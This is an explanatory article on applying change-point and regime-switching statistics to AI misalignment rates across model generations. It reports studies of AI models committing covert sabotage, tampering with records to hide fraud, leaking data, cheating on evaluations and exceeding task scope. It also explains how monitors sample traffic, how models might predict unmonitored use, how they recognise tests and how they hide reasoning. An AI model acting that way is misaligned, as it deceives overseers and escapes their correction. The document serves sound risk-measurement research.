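# Regime-switching and change-point models for AI misalignment risk parameters

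## Misalignment risk parameters and structural breaks

Regime-switching models and change-point models are statistical tools for processes that can change abruptly. An analyst uses a change-point model to estimate where in a sequence the data begin to follow a new pattern. In a regime-switching model, the process moves among a few states, called regimes, each with its own parameter values, and can return to a state it has left. Economists use these tools to date recessions, and engineers use them to detect faults in machinery.

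AI safety has a similar problem. Developers measure how often their existing AI models misbehave and how often their safeguards catch it, then apply those figures to the next model, which may differ from earlier ones. Using change-point and regime-switching models to address this is a proposal that has rarely been tried in published work. As of December 2026, no published study appears to fit a regime-switching model to measurements of misalignment.

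An AI model is misaligned, roughly, when it acts on aims or reasoning that the people responsible for it would reject. A model that deletes a database because it misread a command has made a mistake, whereas one that deletes the logs to hide what it did is misaligned. In August, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published a more exact definition in its *Risk Report* (2026). *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), quotes it in full. Under this definition, a single computation in a given context is misaligned if it influences, or could plausibly influence, the output and a reasonable person who fully understood the situation would find it unethical, illegal, clearly objectionable or contrary to the model's constitution (Anthropic's public statement of how Claude should behave). A computation can meet this definition even if nobody can observe it,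 but researchers can count only what they observe, so every measured rate of misalignment is a proxy.

A misalignment risk parameter is a rate or conditional probability used to estimate the harm misalignment could do, such as the number of misaligned actions per 1,000 trials. For example, in July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. The company reviewed 141,006 runs, according to the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress. That is about 2 incidents per 100,000 runs, with a 95% interval from roughly 0.4 to 6.

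Casar's office also asked which models, period and types of evaluation the runs cover, and whether the three incidents are the only ones. These details matter statistically because a rate pooled over several models averages out any changes between them. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the models were deliberately run without cyber safeguards and reached the internet through a misconfigured third-party test environment, so analysts can infer little from the rate about ordinary use.

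### The decomposition in Anthropic's August 2026 report

Anthropic starts from the total catastrophic harm expected from misaligned computations after safeguards are applied. It concentrates on eight pathways, including undermining safety research, poisoning the training data of future models, and self-exfiltration, in which a model copies itself out of the company's control. It sets aside other sources of risk by claiming that this list of threats is sufficient (Claim 7) and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low (Claim 8).

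It then divides the remaining risk by whether testers know about the misalignment and how widely it appears. Known misalignment is misalignment that Anthropic has reason to think exists. Unknown pervasive misalignment would appear across a broad range of inputs, so training or evaluation should reveal it. Unknown context-dependent misalignment would appear only under conditions narrow enough for testers to miss. For both unknown kinds, Anthropic considers only cases severe enough to contribute to one of the priority pathways.

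Each kind contributes a product of three factors:

risk = (p × h × u for known) + (p × h × u for unknown pervasive) + (p × h × u for unknown context-dependent)

Here p is the probability that the misalignment occurs, h is the expected harm if it does, and u is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. If safeguards either stop a harm completely or fail completely, u is the probability that they fail. Mowshowitz correctly calls the formula an accounting identity, since it holds whatever the numbers are. The risk assessment therefore depends on the estimates, which Anthropic gives in words.

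| Kind of misalignment | Does it occur? (p) | Harm if it does (h) | Mitigation (u) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Yes, by definition probably present | Low (Claim 2) | Likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very unlikely (Claim 3) | No claim of its own | Somewhat likely to be mitigated (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Combined with harm in Claim 4 | Low expected harm (Claim 4) | Likely to be mitigated (Claim 5) |

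These factors are conditional, which limits the data an analyst can use to estimate them. Mowshowitz rejects Claim 6 on these grounds, arguing that if pervasive misalignment exists and nobody knows of it, it has already got past the detectors, so mitigation is unlikely. An analyst who used the catch rate for known misbehaviour as u for pervasive misalignment would be using a number from the wrong population.

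The factors also share causes. Claim 1 is that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to get around oversight unnoticed. Anthropic accepts that if this claim failed, many of its other claims would too. A model that could hide its reasoning would be more likely to have undetected misalignment, could do more damage with it, and would evade the safeguards more often. If p, h and u each doubled, their product would rise eightfold.

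The monitoring of Claude's use inside Anthropic shows how u can change while the measurements behind it stay the same. In Mowshowitz's condensed account, one automated monitor reads a 25% sample of the prompts and completions in which common coding agents might take an impactful action. If it recognised every misaligned action it read, ten attempts scattered at random over that traffic would all escape it with probability 0.75^10, or about 6%. Actual detection is worse, because a second filtering stage, which cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, also threw out most of the genuine detections in two cases. Some agentic use is not monitored at all, and Anthropic concedes that a sufficiently aware AI could in principle predict part of it. If the next model did so and kept its attempts there, the 6% would become nearly 100%, but the monitor's score on the old model's transcripts would not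 change.

### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), the first of the series, rated this category of risk, then called sabotage, as "very low but not negligible". Its *Alignment Risk Update* (7 April 2026), about Claude Mythos Preview, rated the risk "very low, but higher than for previous models". Anthropic raised the rating to "low" in August. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) led with this change.

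Anthropic said it raised the rating because of "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", as quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), but added that its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'". The Next Web concludes that the rating rose because of uncertainty, not new evidence. This slightly oversimplifies, because incidents of this kind are evidence about whether the factors were right, even though Anthropic does not appear to have re-estimated any single one. Anthropic later traced the incidents it had disclosed in July, and one that the UK AI Security Institute reported in August, partly to motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, two alignment problems it had already described for earlier models.

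A Claude model that reviewed the draft with access to internal documents wrote that senior people at the company had argued both for and against the increase in the rating. Mowshowitz would lean towards "medium", though he notes that the rating words seem to have no strict definitions. Outside checking has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their review for the evaluator METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal text, so they could not measure the factors afresh.

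The three ratings do not describe the same quantity, so they do not form a short time series with a step at the end. The February threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but the April and August versions exclude such mistakes. The AI models also changed, from Claude Opus 4.6 in February to Mythos 5 and an unreleased internal model, Model 2, in August.

A rating for a past period can change. In February 2026, Anthropic rated its risk from chemical and biological weapons "very low". It now rates the risk at that time "low", because it later discovered that its blocking filters had not run on its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. The risk was already at the higher level in February, so the revision reflects only a change in the company's knowledge.

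### Five kinds of break

A structural break is a lasting change in the process that generates the data, as opposed to a change in what somebody knows about it. The change point is the position at which it occurs. For AI models the natural unit of time is the model generation, meaning one release or major training version in a developer's sequence. Breaks come in several forms, illustrated here with invented numbers:

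- A jump in level: misaligned actions run at 1 per 1,000 trials for four generations and at 5 per 1,000 from the fifth onward.
- A change of slope: a rate that had been falling by a tenth each generation begins to rise by a tenth.
- A change of spread: the average stays at 2 per 1,000, but generations that used to land between 1 and 3 now land anywhere from 0 to 8.
- A temporary switch: one generation, trained with a faulty grader, cheats on 40 tasks in 1,000, and its successor is back at 2.
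- A failure mode that did not exist before: a model becomes able to work out which of its actions a monitor reads, and misbehaves only where none does.

A temporary switch is not strictly a structural break, because it does not last. It is on the list because an analyst who has seen only the bad generation cannot tell it from a jump, and the two call for different forecasts. A change of spread is easy to overlook because it leaves the average unchanged, but it makes a very bad generation more likely.

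Earlier data are almost irrelevant to a new failure mode. For example, ten thousand clean trials on models that could not recognise a monitor provide hardly any information about a model that can. The parameter for the new failure mode had no meaningful value before, so there is no earlier level from which to measure a jump.

Evaluations can also miss a break. Axios quotes Anthropic as saying it is less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier ones, because its most concrete task-based evaluations no longer register increases in capability. Once a test has reached its ceiling, flat scores could mean either no change in capability or a large one.

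### The continuity and discontinuity hypotheses

Under the continuity hypothesis, the next generation's parameters follow from those of earlier generations, though they can still change, such as along a steady trend. Under the discontinuity hypothesis, the next generation's parameters may be drawn afresh, so earlier data provide little information about them. The new values can be better or worse. For example, a developer that repairs a bad training environment may produce a sudden drop in misbehaviour.

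Evidence from the scaling of AI models supports both gradual and abrupt change. In a memo summarising *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli et al., 2022), Anthropic explains that aggregate performance improves predictably as developers add computing power, data and model size. Individual capabilities do not, and the ability to do a specific task can emerge abruptly. Both findings concern what models can do. Neither is direct evidence about what models tend to do, which misalignment parameters also depend on.

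Anthropic draws on both hypotheses. Part of its case for Claim 3 rests on experience with earlier Claude models, and its list of limitations includes the possibility that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale". Mowshowitz shares that worry and explains how propensities could change suddenly. A model that understands the consequences of getting caught will not try a strategy until it has a real prospect of working, so the behaviour may appear suddenly, well after the capability. He argues from how people behave when they have only one chance. The argument is coherent, but it assumes that a model weighs its chances in this way, and an analogy with people cannot establish that current models do.

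Outcomes can change suddenly even when the underlying quantity changes gradually. The essay *AI can suddenly become dangerous despite gradual progress* gives the example of chess engines, whose Elo ratings rose by about 50 points a year for forty years. In 2000 a grandmaster could expect to win 90% of games against a computer, and ten years later to lose 90%. (Under the standard Elo formula, ignoring draws, that reversal requires about 760 points, which would take about fifteen years, not ten, at 50 points a year.) The rating rises in a straight line, but the winning percentage follows an S-shaped curve that is steepest when the two sides are evenly matched. An analyst who saw only the percentages, at widely spaced dates, could easily infer a structural break. Whether a trend counts as continuous can therefore depend on which quantity the analyst tracks.

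### Bayesian terms in a small example

Bayesian statistics lets an analyst assign probabilities to both hypotheses and update them as data arrive. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that earlier generations took misaligned actions at a rate of 1 per 1,000 trials, estimated from enough data that its uncertainty is negligible. A new generation takes 3 misaligned actions in 1,000 trials. Under continuity, its true rate is still 1 per 1,000. Under discontinuity, the rate could be 1, 3 or 10 per 1,000, and the analyst considers these equally probable before seeing the count.

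Those starting probabilities are the prior. The likelihood is the probability of the observed count if a particular rate is the true one. For rare events, the Poisson formula gives this probability as λᵏe^(−λ)/k!, where λ is the expected count and k is the observed count. The analyst multiplies the prior by the likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%, to get the posterior, the analyst's updated belief. The calculation within the discontinuity hypothesis runs as follows.

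| Rate per 1,000 | Prior | Likelihood of 3 events | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 0.061 | 0.020 | 21% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0.224 | 0.075 | 76% |
| 10 | 1/3 | 0.008 | 0.003 | 3% |

The fourth column adds up to 0.098, which is the marginal likelihood of the discontinuity hypothesis, meaning the probability of the data averaged over the unknown rate. Continuity allows only one rate, so its marginal likelihood is the 0.061 in the first row. The ratio of the two, about 1.6, is the Bayes factor in favour of discontinuity, and it multiplies the prior odds. For example, a prior break probability (also called the hazard) of 10% gives odds of 1 to 9, which become about 1.6 to 9, or a probability of about 15%.

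The observed rate has tripled, but the analyst's belief in a break has risen by only five percentage points. The rise is small partly because 3 events are not very surprising when 1 is expected, and partly because the Bayes factor averages over all the candidate rates. A rate of 3 fits the data 3.7 times as well as a rate of 1, but the discontinuity hypothesis also puts prior weight on rates that fit no better or much worse. Being vaguer about the size of a break makes a moderate break harder to detect. For example, adding a fourth candidate of 30 per 1,000, with a quarter of the prior on each, lowers the Bayes factor to 1.2 on the same data.

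Six misaligned actions in the same 1,000 trials would have given a Bayes factor of about 74 and raised the break probability from 10% to 89%. No misaligned actions would have given a factor of 0.38 and lowered the probability to 4%. Most of that 4% is the harmless case in which the fresh draw landed on the old rate, so the chance that the rate had really gone up would be about half a percent. This is reassuring only about behaviour the trials could have provoked, because a model that misbehaves only where it expects no monitor would also have produced no misaligned actions.

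## What data successive model generations provide

A developer can run an evaluation thousands of times on one model but has only a handful of comparable models to test. Data on misalignment therefore have two sample sizes, the number of trials within each generation and the number of generations. An analyst needs data from many generations to forecast the next model.

### Two sample sizes

Suppose the true rates of successive generations scatter around a long-run average p with variance τ² (tau squared), and testers run n trials on each of G generations. The variance of the observed average rate is then about

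τ²/G + p(1 − p)/(nG)

The first term comes from real differences between generations, and the second from chance in the trials. Adding trials shrinks only the second term. In an invented example, the average rate is 5 per 1,000 and the spread between generations (τ) is 2 per 1,000.

| Generations | Trials in each | Total trials | Standard error, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 1.34 |
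| 5 | 100,000 | 500,000 | 0.90 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.95 |

Adding five generations and 5,000 trials improves the estimate almost as much as adding 495,000 trials to the original five generations. With only five generations, the standard error cannot fall below 0.89, however many trials are run.

A forecast for the next generation is less certain than the estimated average, because that generation will also differ from the average. The forecast's standard error is at least τ√(1 + 1/G), or about 2.2 per 1,000 in this example. The analyst must also estimate τ. If the rates of five generations are normally distributed and perfectly measured, a 95% interval for τ runs from about 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate, so for an estimate of 2 per 1,000 it runs from 1.2 to 5.7 per 1,000.

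The formula also probably overstates the information in both samples, because it treats generations and trials as independent. A model and its successor often share training data and methods, so five generations may provide less information than five independent draws. Trials can be correlated too. In one experiment in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) asked AI models to grade transcripts, and calculated each percentage from 90 calls to a model, covering only 18 transcripts. If repeated calls on the same transcript had a correlation of 0.5, the 90 calls would provide about as much information as 30 independent ones.

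The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran five leading models 475 times each to see how often they cheated on cybersecurity tasks. All five cheated, and the stronger models were not more likely to do so, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). AISI infers that cheating depends more on how developers train and align a model than on its raw capability. The 2,375 runs are good evidence about those five models, but they provide only five data points for testing a relationship with capability. A correlation across five points has to exceed about 0.88 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so AISI could easily have missed a moderate one.

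### Rare events within one model

Testers often see no misaligned actions at all. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three. After 1,000 trials with no misaligned actions, the upper bound is about 3 per 1,000. Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million such trials.

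Lynch and colleagues, for example, placed AI agents in a simulated AI company and had them help with an experiment the agents might object to. An agent committed covert sabotage if it secretly changed the work while presenting it as legitimate. Ten of the twelve models never did this in 20 runs each, 200 in total. The rule of three puts the average rate of these ten models below 1.5%. For any one of them, the bound is only about 14% (the rule gives 15%, but it is slightly loose for so few trials). An eleventh model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, committed covert sabotage in 11 of its 20 runs, so an analyst has no good reason to apply the 1.5% bound to a model outside the ten.

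Two recent methods estimate rates that ordinary testing would take far too long to measure. The first, from *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), uses each prompt's elicitation probability, which is the chance that the prompt produces a given bad output. A prompt that fails to produce the output once may still produce it occasionally. As a developer tries more prompts, the highest elicitation probability among them tends to rise. If Q(n) is the level that only one prompt in n exceeds, −log Q(n) falls roughly as a power of n. The researchers fit this curve to the ten highest values in a small test and extend it to larger n.

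Suppose, with invented numbers, that the top prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million and the top prompt in 1,000 has one in 10,000. The base-10 exponent goes from −6 to −4, so it is multiplied by two-thirds. Applying the same factor again gives about 0.2% for the top prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the top prompt in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts would probably not show the behaviour, but a large deployment would.

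Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts came within a factor of ten of the true value. In tests of the highest elicitation probability, their method underestimated it 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on a log-normal curve. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they make a model look safer than it is.

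In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (September 2026), Yang, Mittal and colleagues estimate how often a model's own randomness leads to a particular output when the prompt is fixed. They use a form of importance sampling. They alter a copy of the model's weights to make the rare event common, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They then sample from the copy and weight each output by its probability under the original divided by its probability under the copy. If the event has a probability of one in a billion in the original and one in ten in the copy, a typical occurrence in the copy's samples counts as one hundred-millionth of an occurrence.

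The researchers tested this method on more than 300 events with probabilities as low as one in a billion. For the most verifiable events with probabilities below one in ten million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain repeated sampling, even counting the compute used to train the copy. The models were small (GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2), partly because checking the method takes so many samples. The researchers used events whose true probability they could establish independently, such as the presence of particular tokens (the units of text a model produces), so the results do not yet show that the method works for misaligned actions by a frontier agent.

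Neither method can forecast the next model. Yang and colleagues estimate a property of one fixed set of weights, and a new generation has different weights. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and note that even data from a beta test would not account for shifts over time. Both methods reduce the p(1 − p)/(nG) term in the variance formula but leave τ²/G unchanged. A developer could apply them to every generation to detect changes in rates too low for ordinary tests, but each generation would still supply only one data point.

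### Series that span generations

Few published studies apply one test to successive models. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) comes close to the ideal design. Twenty-six professional red teamers (people who try to make a model misbehave) wrote 726 prompts asking for help with illegal activity, disinformation or unethical behaviour. Half were text only, and half also used images. The researchers gave the same prompts to four models and later to their successors, and collected 82,256 human ratings of how harmful the responses were. The attack success rate is the share of attacks that drew harmful content.

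| Model family | Older model | Newer model | Change, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (4o, then 5) | 19% | 27% | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet (3.5, then 4.5) | 9% | 19% | +10 |
| Pixtral (12B, then Large) | 62% | 55% | −7 |
| Qwen (VL Plus, then Omni) | 39% | 34% | −5 |

These figures measure how well a model resists misuse, which is only loosely related to whether it would misbehave on its own. If there is no common trend, changes of this size imply that τ, the spread between generations, is roughly 5 percentage points. Sampling error with 726 prompts is at most about 2 points in each rate, so chance does not explain most of the movement.

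Some of that movement may have come from the raters. Seventeen people rated the older models and twelve rated the newer ones. Ford and colleagues fitted a statistical model that allows for differences in severity between raters, but the change of panel probably made comparisons between phases less precise. The standard error is 0.06 or 0.07 when they compare GPT-4o with another model of the same phase, and about 0.24 when they compare it with a model of the later phase. An analyst of structural breaks needs the comparison over time, which is the least precise in the study.

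The paper's baseline rates are also inconsistent. The table above uses the rates in the appendix, which match the reported changes. The main text gives much lower rates for two of the older models, including 4.3% for GPT-4o on text-only prompts, where the appendix has 30%. GPT-5 scored 26% on those prompts, so the GPT family became either slightly safer or about six times worse, depending on which baseline is right. Even if this were resolved, each family would have only two data points, which can show a change but cannot distinguish a jump from a steady trend.

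Lynch and colleagues provide longer series, including one of four successive versions of Claude Opus. They ran the same scenarios on each version with the same automated auditor, and a GPT-5.5 judge classified every run. The table gives the number of runs, out of 20, in which each version showed each of three kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
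| Interfering with an experiment without permission, but disclosing it | 8 | 13 | 2 | 5 |
| Tampering with company records to hide fraud | 2 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Sending confidential information outside the company | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

The fall from 13 to 2 in the top row is too large to be chance alone. The 95% intervals, 43% to 82% for Opus 4.6 and 3% to 30% for Opus 4.7, do not overlap. Most of the other differences could be due to chance. Which generation does worst also depends on the behaviour, so a single "misalignment rate" for each version would hide that some behaviours improve while others get worse.

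The main weakness of these series is that the researchers searched for interesting failures and refined each scenario against particular models, which tends to make those models look worse than the others. They refined the interference scenario mainly against Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their later refinements of the leaking scenario focused more on Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Opus 4.7 has the highest count in that scenario. Opus 4.5 had leaked more often in earlier versions of it. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these rates. The same warning applies to reading the rows as trends, although the data do show that measured rates can change a lot between adjacent versions.

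Whether misalignment appears to rise or fall across three successive OpenAI models depends on the test. AISI placed the models in simulated cybersecurity environments and counted how often they carried out a supply-chain attack on targets outside the scope of their task. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports rates of 0% for GPT-5.5 (in a smaller set of tests), 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 29.2% for GPT-6 Astra, an apparently accelerating rise. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a different test, of whether models exceed their scope when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without production safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra 0%. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra also produced about half as many serious misalignment flags as its predecessor.

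These results can all be correct. AISI found that GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer out-of-scope attacks when told that anything not listed was out of scope, so the model may have become better at respecting clear limits and worse at inferring unstated ones. An analyst who had only one of the tests would still forecast the wrong direction for the other.

OpenAI cancelled the release of the next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal tests showed that it deceived users more and exceeded its authority more than earlier versions, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*. OpenAI then released GPT-6.2 Astra, which performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment evaluations, according to the system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A series of released models would therefore look roughly flat over this period, even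 though the developer had seen a marked deterioration. Developers have good reason to withhold their worst models, but doing so makes estimates of τ from public data too low.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates for many current models, measured over 25 scenarios. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. These rates compare developers at one date, so they don't show change over time. They could become a useful series if Gray Swan runs the same scenarios on each successor model.

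### Breaks caused by measurement

A recorded rate can jump without any change in the model's behaviour, most simply because the test is new. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that Claude Opus 5.5 has a cheating rate of 11% on CheatBench, a benchmark from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety. That is nearly three times its rate on Gray Swan's scenarios. An analyst who combined older results from one benchmark with newer results from the other would find a structural break even though the model had not changed.

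Small changes in settings can have a similar effect. In the grading experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Opus 4.8 gave a wrong label in 50.0% of calls when its output was limited to 10,000 tokens. The rate rose to 74.4% when they raised the limit to 32,000, because the lower limit had cut off some responses before the model gave a label.

The usual remedy is to run the older models on the new test as well, as OpenAI did with its scope evaluation. This makes the two figures comparable, but the choice of test can still favor the newer model. OpenAI designed that evaluation in response to its agents' attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. A test aimed at a known weakness of earlier models will tend to show improvement once the developer has worked on that weakness, even if other weaknesses have grown.

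Tests also saturate, as Anthropic's task-based evaluations did with Model 2. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two models scored close to 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite. Misalignment tests can saturate at either end. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 of its runs in the fraud scenario, so a worse successor could not score higher. If a model scores 0%, the test cannot show whether its successor is better, and a long run of zeros can hide large changes in a rate that was always too low for the test to detect.

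Two other problems are harder to see in the data, because the test itself stays the same. Some models recognise that they are in a test, and some misbehave in ways that the monitor misses. Let r be the rate of misaligned actions when the model does not suspect a test, s the rate when it does, a the share of trials in which it does, and d the share of misaligned actions that the monitor detects. The rate that testers record is then

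d × [(1 − a) × r + a × s]

Suppose that a model takes 5 misaligned actions per 1,000 trials when it suspects nothing and none when it suspects a test, and that the monitor detects every misaligned action. If the share of trials the model recognises as tests rises from 20% to 80% between generations, the recorded rate falls from 4 to 1 per 1,000. If the monitor also starts missing half of the misaligned actions, the recorded rate falls to 0.5 per 1,000. Behaviour outside the tests has not improved. A change-point model fitted to these counts would correctly detect a break in the recorded rate, but the analyst could not use it to determine whether the change was in the misaligned-action rate without suspicion, the rate with suspicion, the share of tests recognised, or the monitor's detection rate.

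Some evidence suggests that a is rising. OpenAI's system card, as quoted by Mowshowitz, reports more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* reports that Anthropic thinks models may recognise evaluations more consistently than researchers believe. Evaluation awareness can substantially affect measured rates. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed anyone in a standard scenario, but did so about 7% of the time when researchers suppressed its internal representations of being in a test.

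Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it suspected a test in 12 of its 20 runs in the sabotage scenario. It committed covert sabotage in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8. These samples are too small to show whether suspicion affected whether it committed sabotage, and the count may miss runs in which the model recognised the test without writing so.

The detection share d depends partly on how much of their reasoning models write down, because many monitors read that text. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published by the UK's AISI in December 2026, reports that several properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that some are weakening faster than the institute's researchers expected. Models can now solve harder problems without writing out the steps, and are better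 at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, according to *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the findings from 凤凰网.

OpenAI's own figures also give reason not to assume that d stays constant from one generation to the next. When testers told models to modify their written reasoning in some way, GPT-5.5 Thinking complied in 1.7% of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%, according to Financial Express. These figures show what models can do on request, not how often they hide anything unprompted. Testers can measure d directly by planting known misaligned actions in each generation's transcripts and counting how many the monitor catches.

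### The running example

Statistical methods are easier to compare on an invented data set without these complications. Suppose a developer has built six successive generations of a model and run the same 1,000 trials on each. The developer has withheld no generation, the monitor catches every misaligned action, and no model recognises the test. The counts are as follows.

| Generation | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
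|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned actions in 1,000 trials | 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 12 |

Let λ be a generation's true rate per 1,000 trials. As in the earlier Bayesian example, the count follows a Poisson distribution, here with mean λ. The analyst gives λ an exponential prior with mean 5 and density (1/5)e^(−λ/5). This prior favours low rates without excluding high ones, putting 63% of the probability below 5 per 1,000, about 14% above 10, and 5% above 15.

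With this prior, if G generations share a single rate and produce K misaligned actions between them, the posterior mean of that rate is (K + 1)/(G + 0.2). The first five generations produced 24 misaligned actions, which gives a posterior mean of 4.8 per 1,000. All six produced 36, which gives 6.0. The sixth generation alone gives 10.8, a little below its observed 12 because the prior pulls the estimate down.

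The data provide little information about τ, the spread in true rates between generations. Poisson counts have a variance equal to their mean, so any extra variance suggests that the true rates differ. The first five counts have a mean of 4.8 and a variance of only 0.7, so the estimate of τ is zero. Adding the sixth raises the mean to 6.0, the variance to 9.2 and the estimate of τ to about 1.8 per 1,000. An analyst forecasting the seventh generation could defend a rate of 4.8, 6.0 or 10.8, depending on whether the sixth result was a passing anomaly, ordinary variation around a constant rate, or the start of a new level.

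## Change-point detection with few generations

In the running example, the count of misaligned actions jumps to 12 at generation 6. An analyst can examine this jump in hindsight, using all six counts (offline detection), or set a rule in advance and apply it as each model arrives (online detection).

### One rate or two

The simplest change-point model has two rates, one for all generations before the change point and one for all generations from it onward, drawn independently from the same prior. The competing model has a single rate throughout. To compare the models, the analyst needs the marginal likelihood of each segment, a stretch of generations that share a rate.

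*Simulation-based Bayesian analysis for multiple changepoints* (2010) derives this for Poisson counts with a gamma prior, a family that includes the exponential prior of the running example. The derivation multiplies the prior density by the Poisson probability of each count and then integrates over the unknown rate. The integral has a standard solution. For a segment of G generations with counts y₁ to y_G, adding up to K misaligned actions, the result is

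marginal likelihood = 0.2 × K! / [(G + 0.2)^(K+1) × y₁! × … × y_G!]

The 0.2 is one divided by the prior mean of 5. The marginal likelihood of a model with several segments is the product of the segments' marginal likelihoods.

With one rate for all six generations, K is 36 and the marginal likelihood is 1.25 × 10⁻⁷. If the rate changed at generation 6, the first five generations contribute 2.62 × 10⁻⁵ and the sixth contributes 0.0187, for a product of 4.89 × 10⁻⁷. The Bayes factor for a break at generation 6 is therefore about 3.9.

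That figure is right only if the analyst singled out generation 6 before seeing its count. Otherwise the new rate could have started at any generation from 2 to 6, and the analyst must average over all five positions.

| First generation at the new rate | Bayes factor against a single rate | Probability of this position, given exactly one break |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 11% |
| 3 | 0.42 | 7% |
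| 4 | 0.48 | 8% |
| 5 | 0.70 | 11% |
| 6 | 3.91 | 63% |

With equal weight on each position, the average Bayes factor is about 1.2. If the prior probability of a break was 10%, a Bayes factor of 3.9 raises it to 30%, but one of 1.2 raises it only to 12%. Averaging over positions removes nearly all of the evidence for a break from the same counts, because four-fifths of the prior weight went to positions that fit worse than no break.

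The Poisson model in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) has a categorical prior on the change point's position, so an analyst can give each generation its own prior probability. Suppose the developer changed its training method at generation 6, so the analyst put 60% of the weight there and 10% on each of the other generations. The Bayes factor would then be 2.6. Unequal weights are legitimate only if the analyst chose them before seeing the counts, since almost any generation has something new about it that could justify extra weight afterwards.

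There may also have been more than one break. Six generations can be divided into segments in only 32 ways, so the analyst can evaluate every one. Fifty generations can be divided in more than 500 trillion ways, but Rigaill, Lebarbier and Robin (2010), in *Exact posterior distributions over the segmentation space and model selection*, show how to sum over all of them exactly with a few matrix multiplications. In the running example, if zero to five breaks are equally likely beforehand, the posterior probability is 24% for no break, 29% for one and 20% for two, and falls to 6% for five. One break is the most probable, but six generations provide very little information about the number of breaks.

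### Significance tests when the data choose the date

A significance test can seem to give a much firmer answer. The usual statistic is twice the logarithm of the ratio of the two-rate model's maximum likelihood to the one-rate model's. For a break at generation 6, it is 5.92. If the date is fixed in advance and the rate doesn't actually change, this statistic exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time in large samples. The corresponding p-value for 5.92 is about 1.5%, which most researchers would report as a significant break.

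The p-value is wrong if the analyst chose the most striking split after looking at the counts. This amounts to using the largest of five statistics, which exceeds 3.84 much more often than any one of them does. The statistician Robert Davies studied the general form of this problem in the 1970s. Standard theory assumes that every parameter has a definite meaning under both hypotheses, but if there was no break, there is no break date to estimate. The test statistics therefore follow nonstandard distributions and need their own tables, as *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change With Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 1993) explains.

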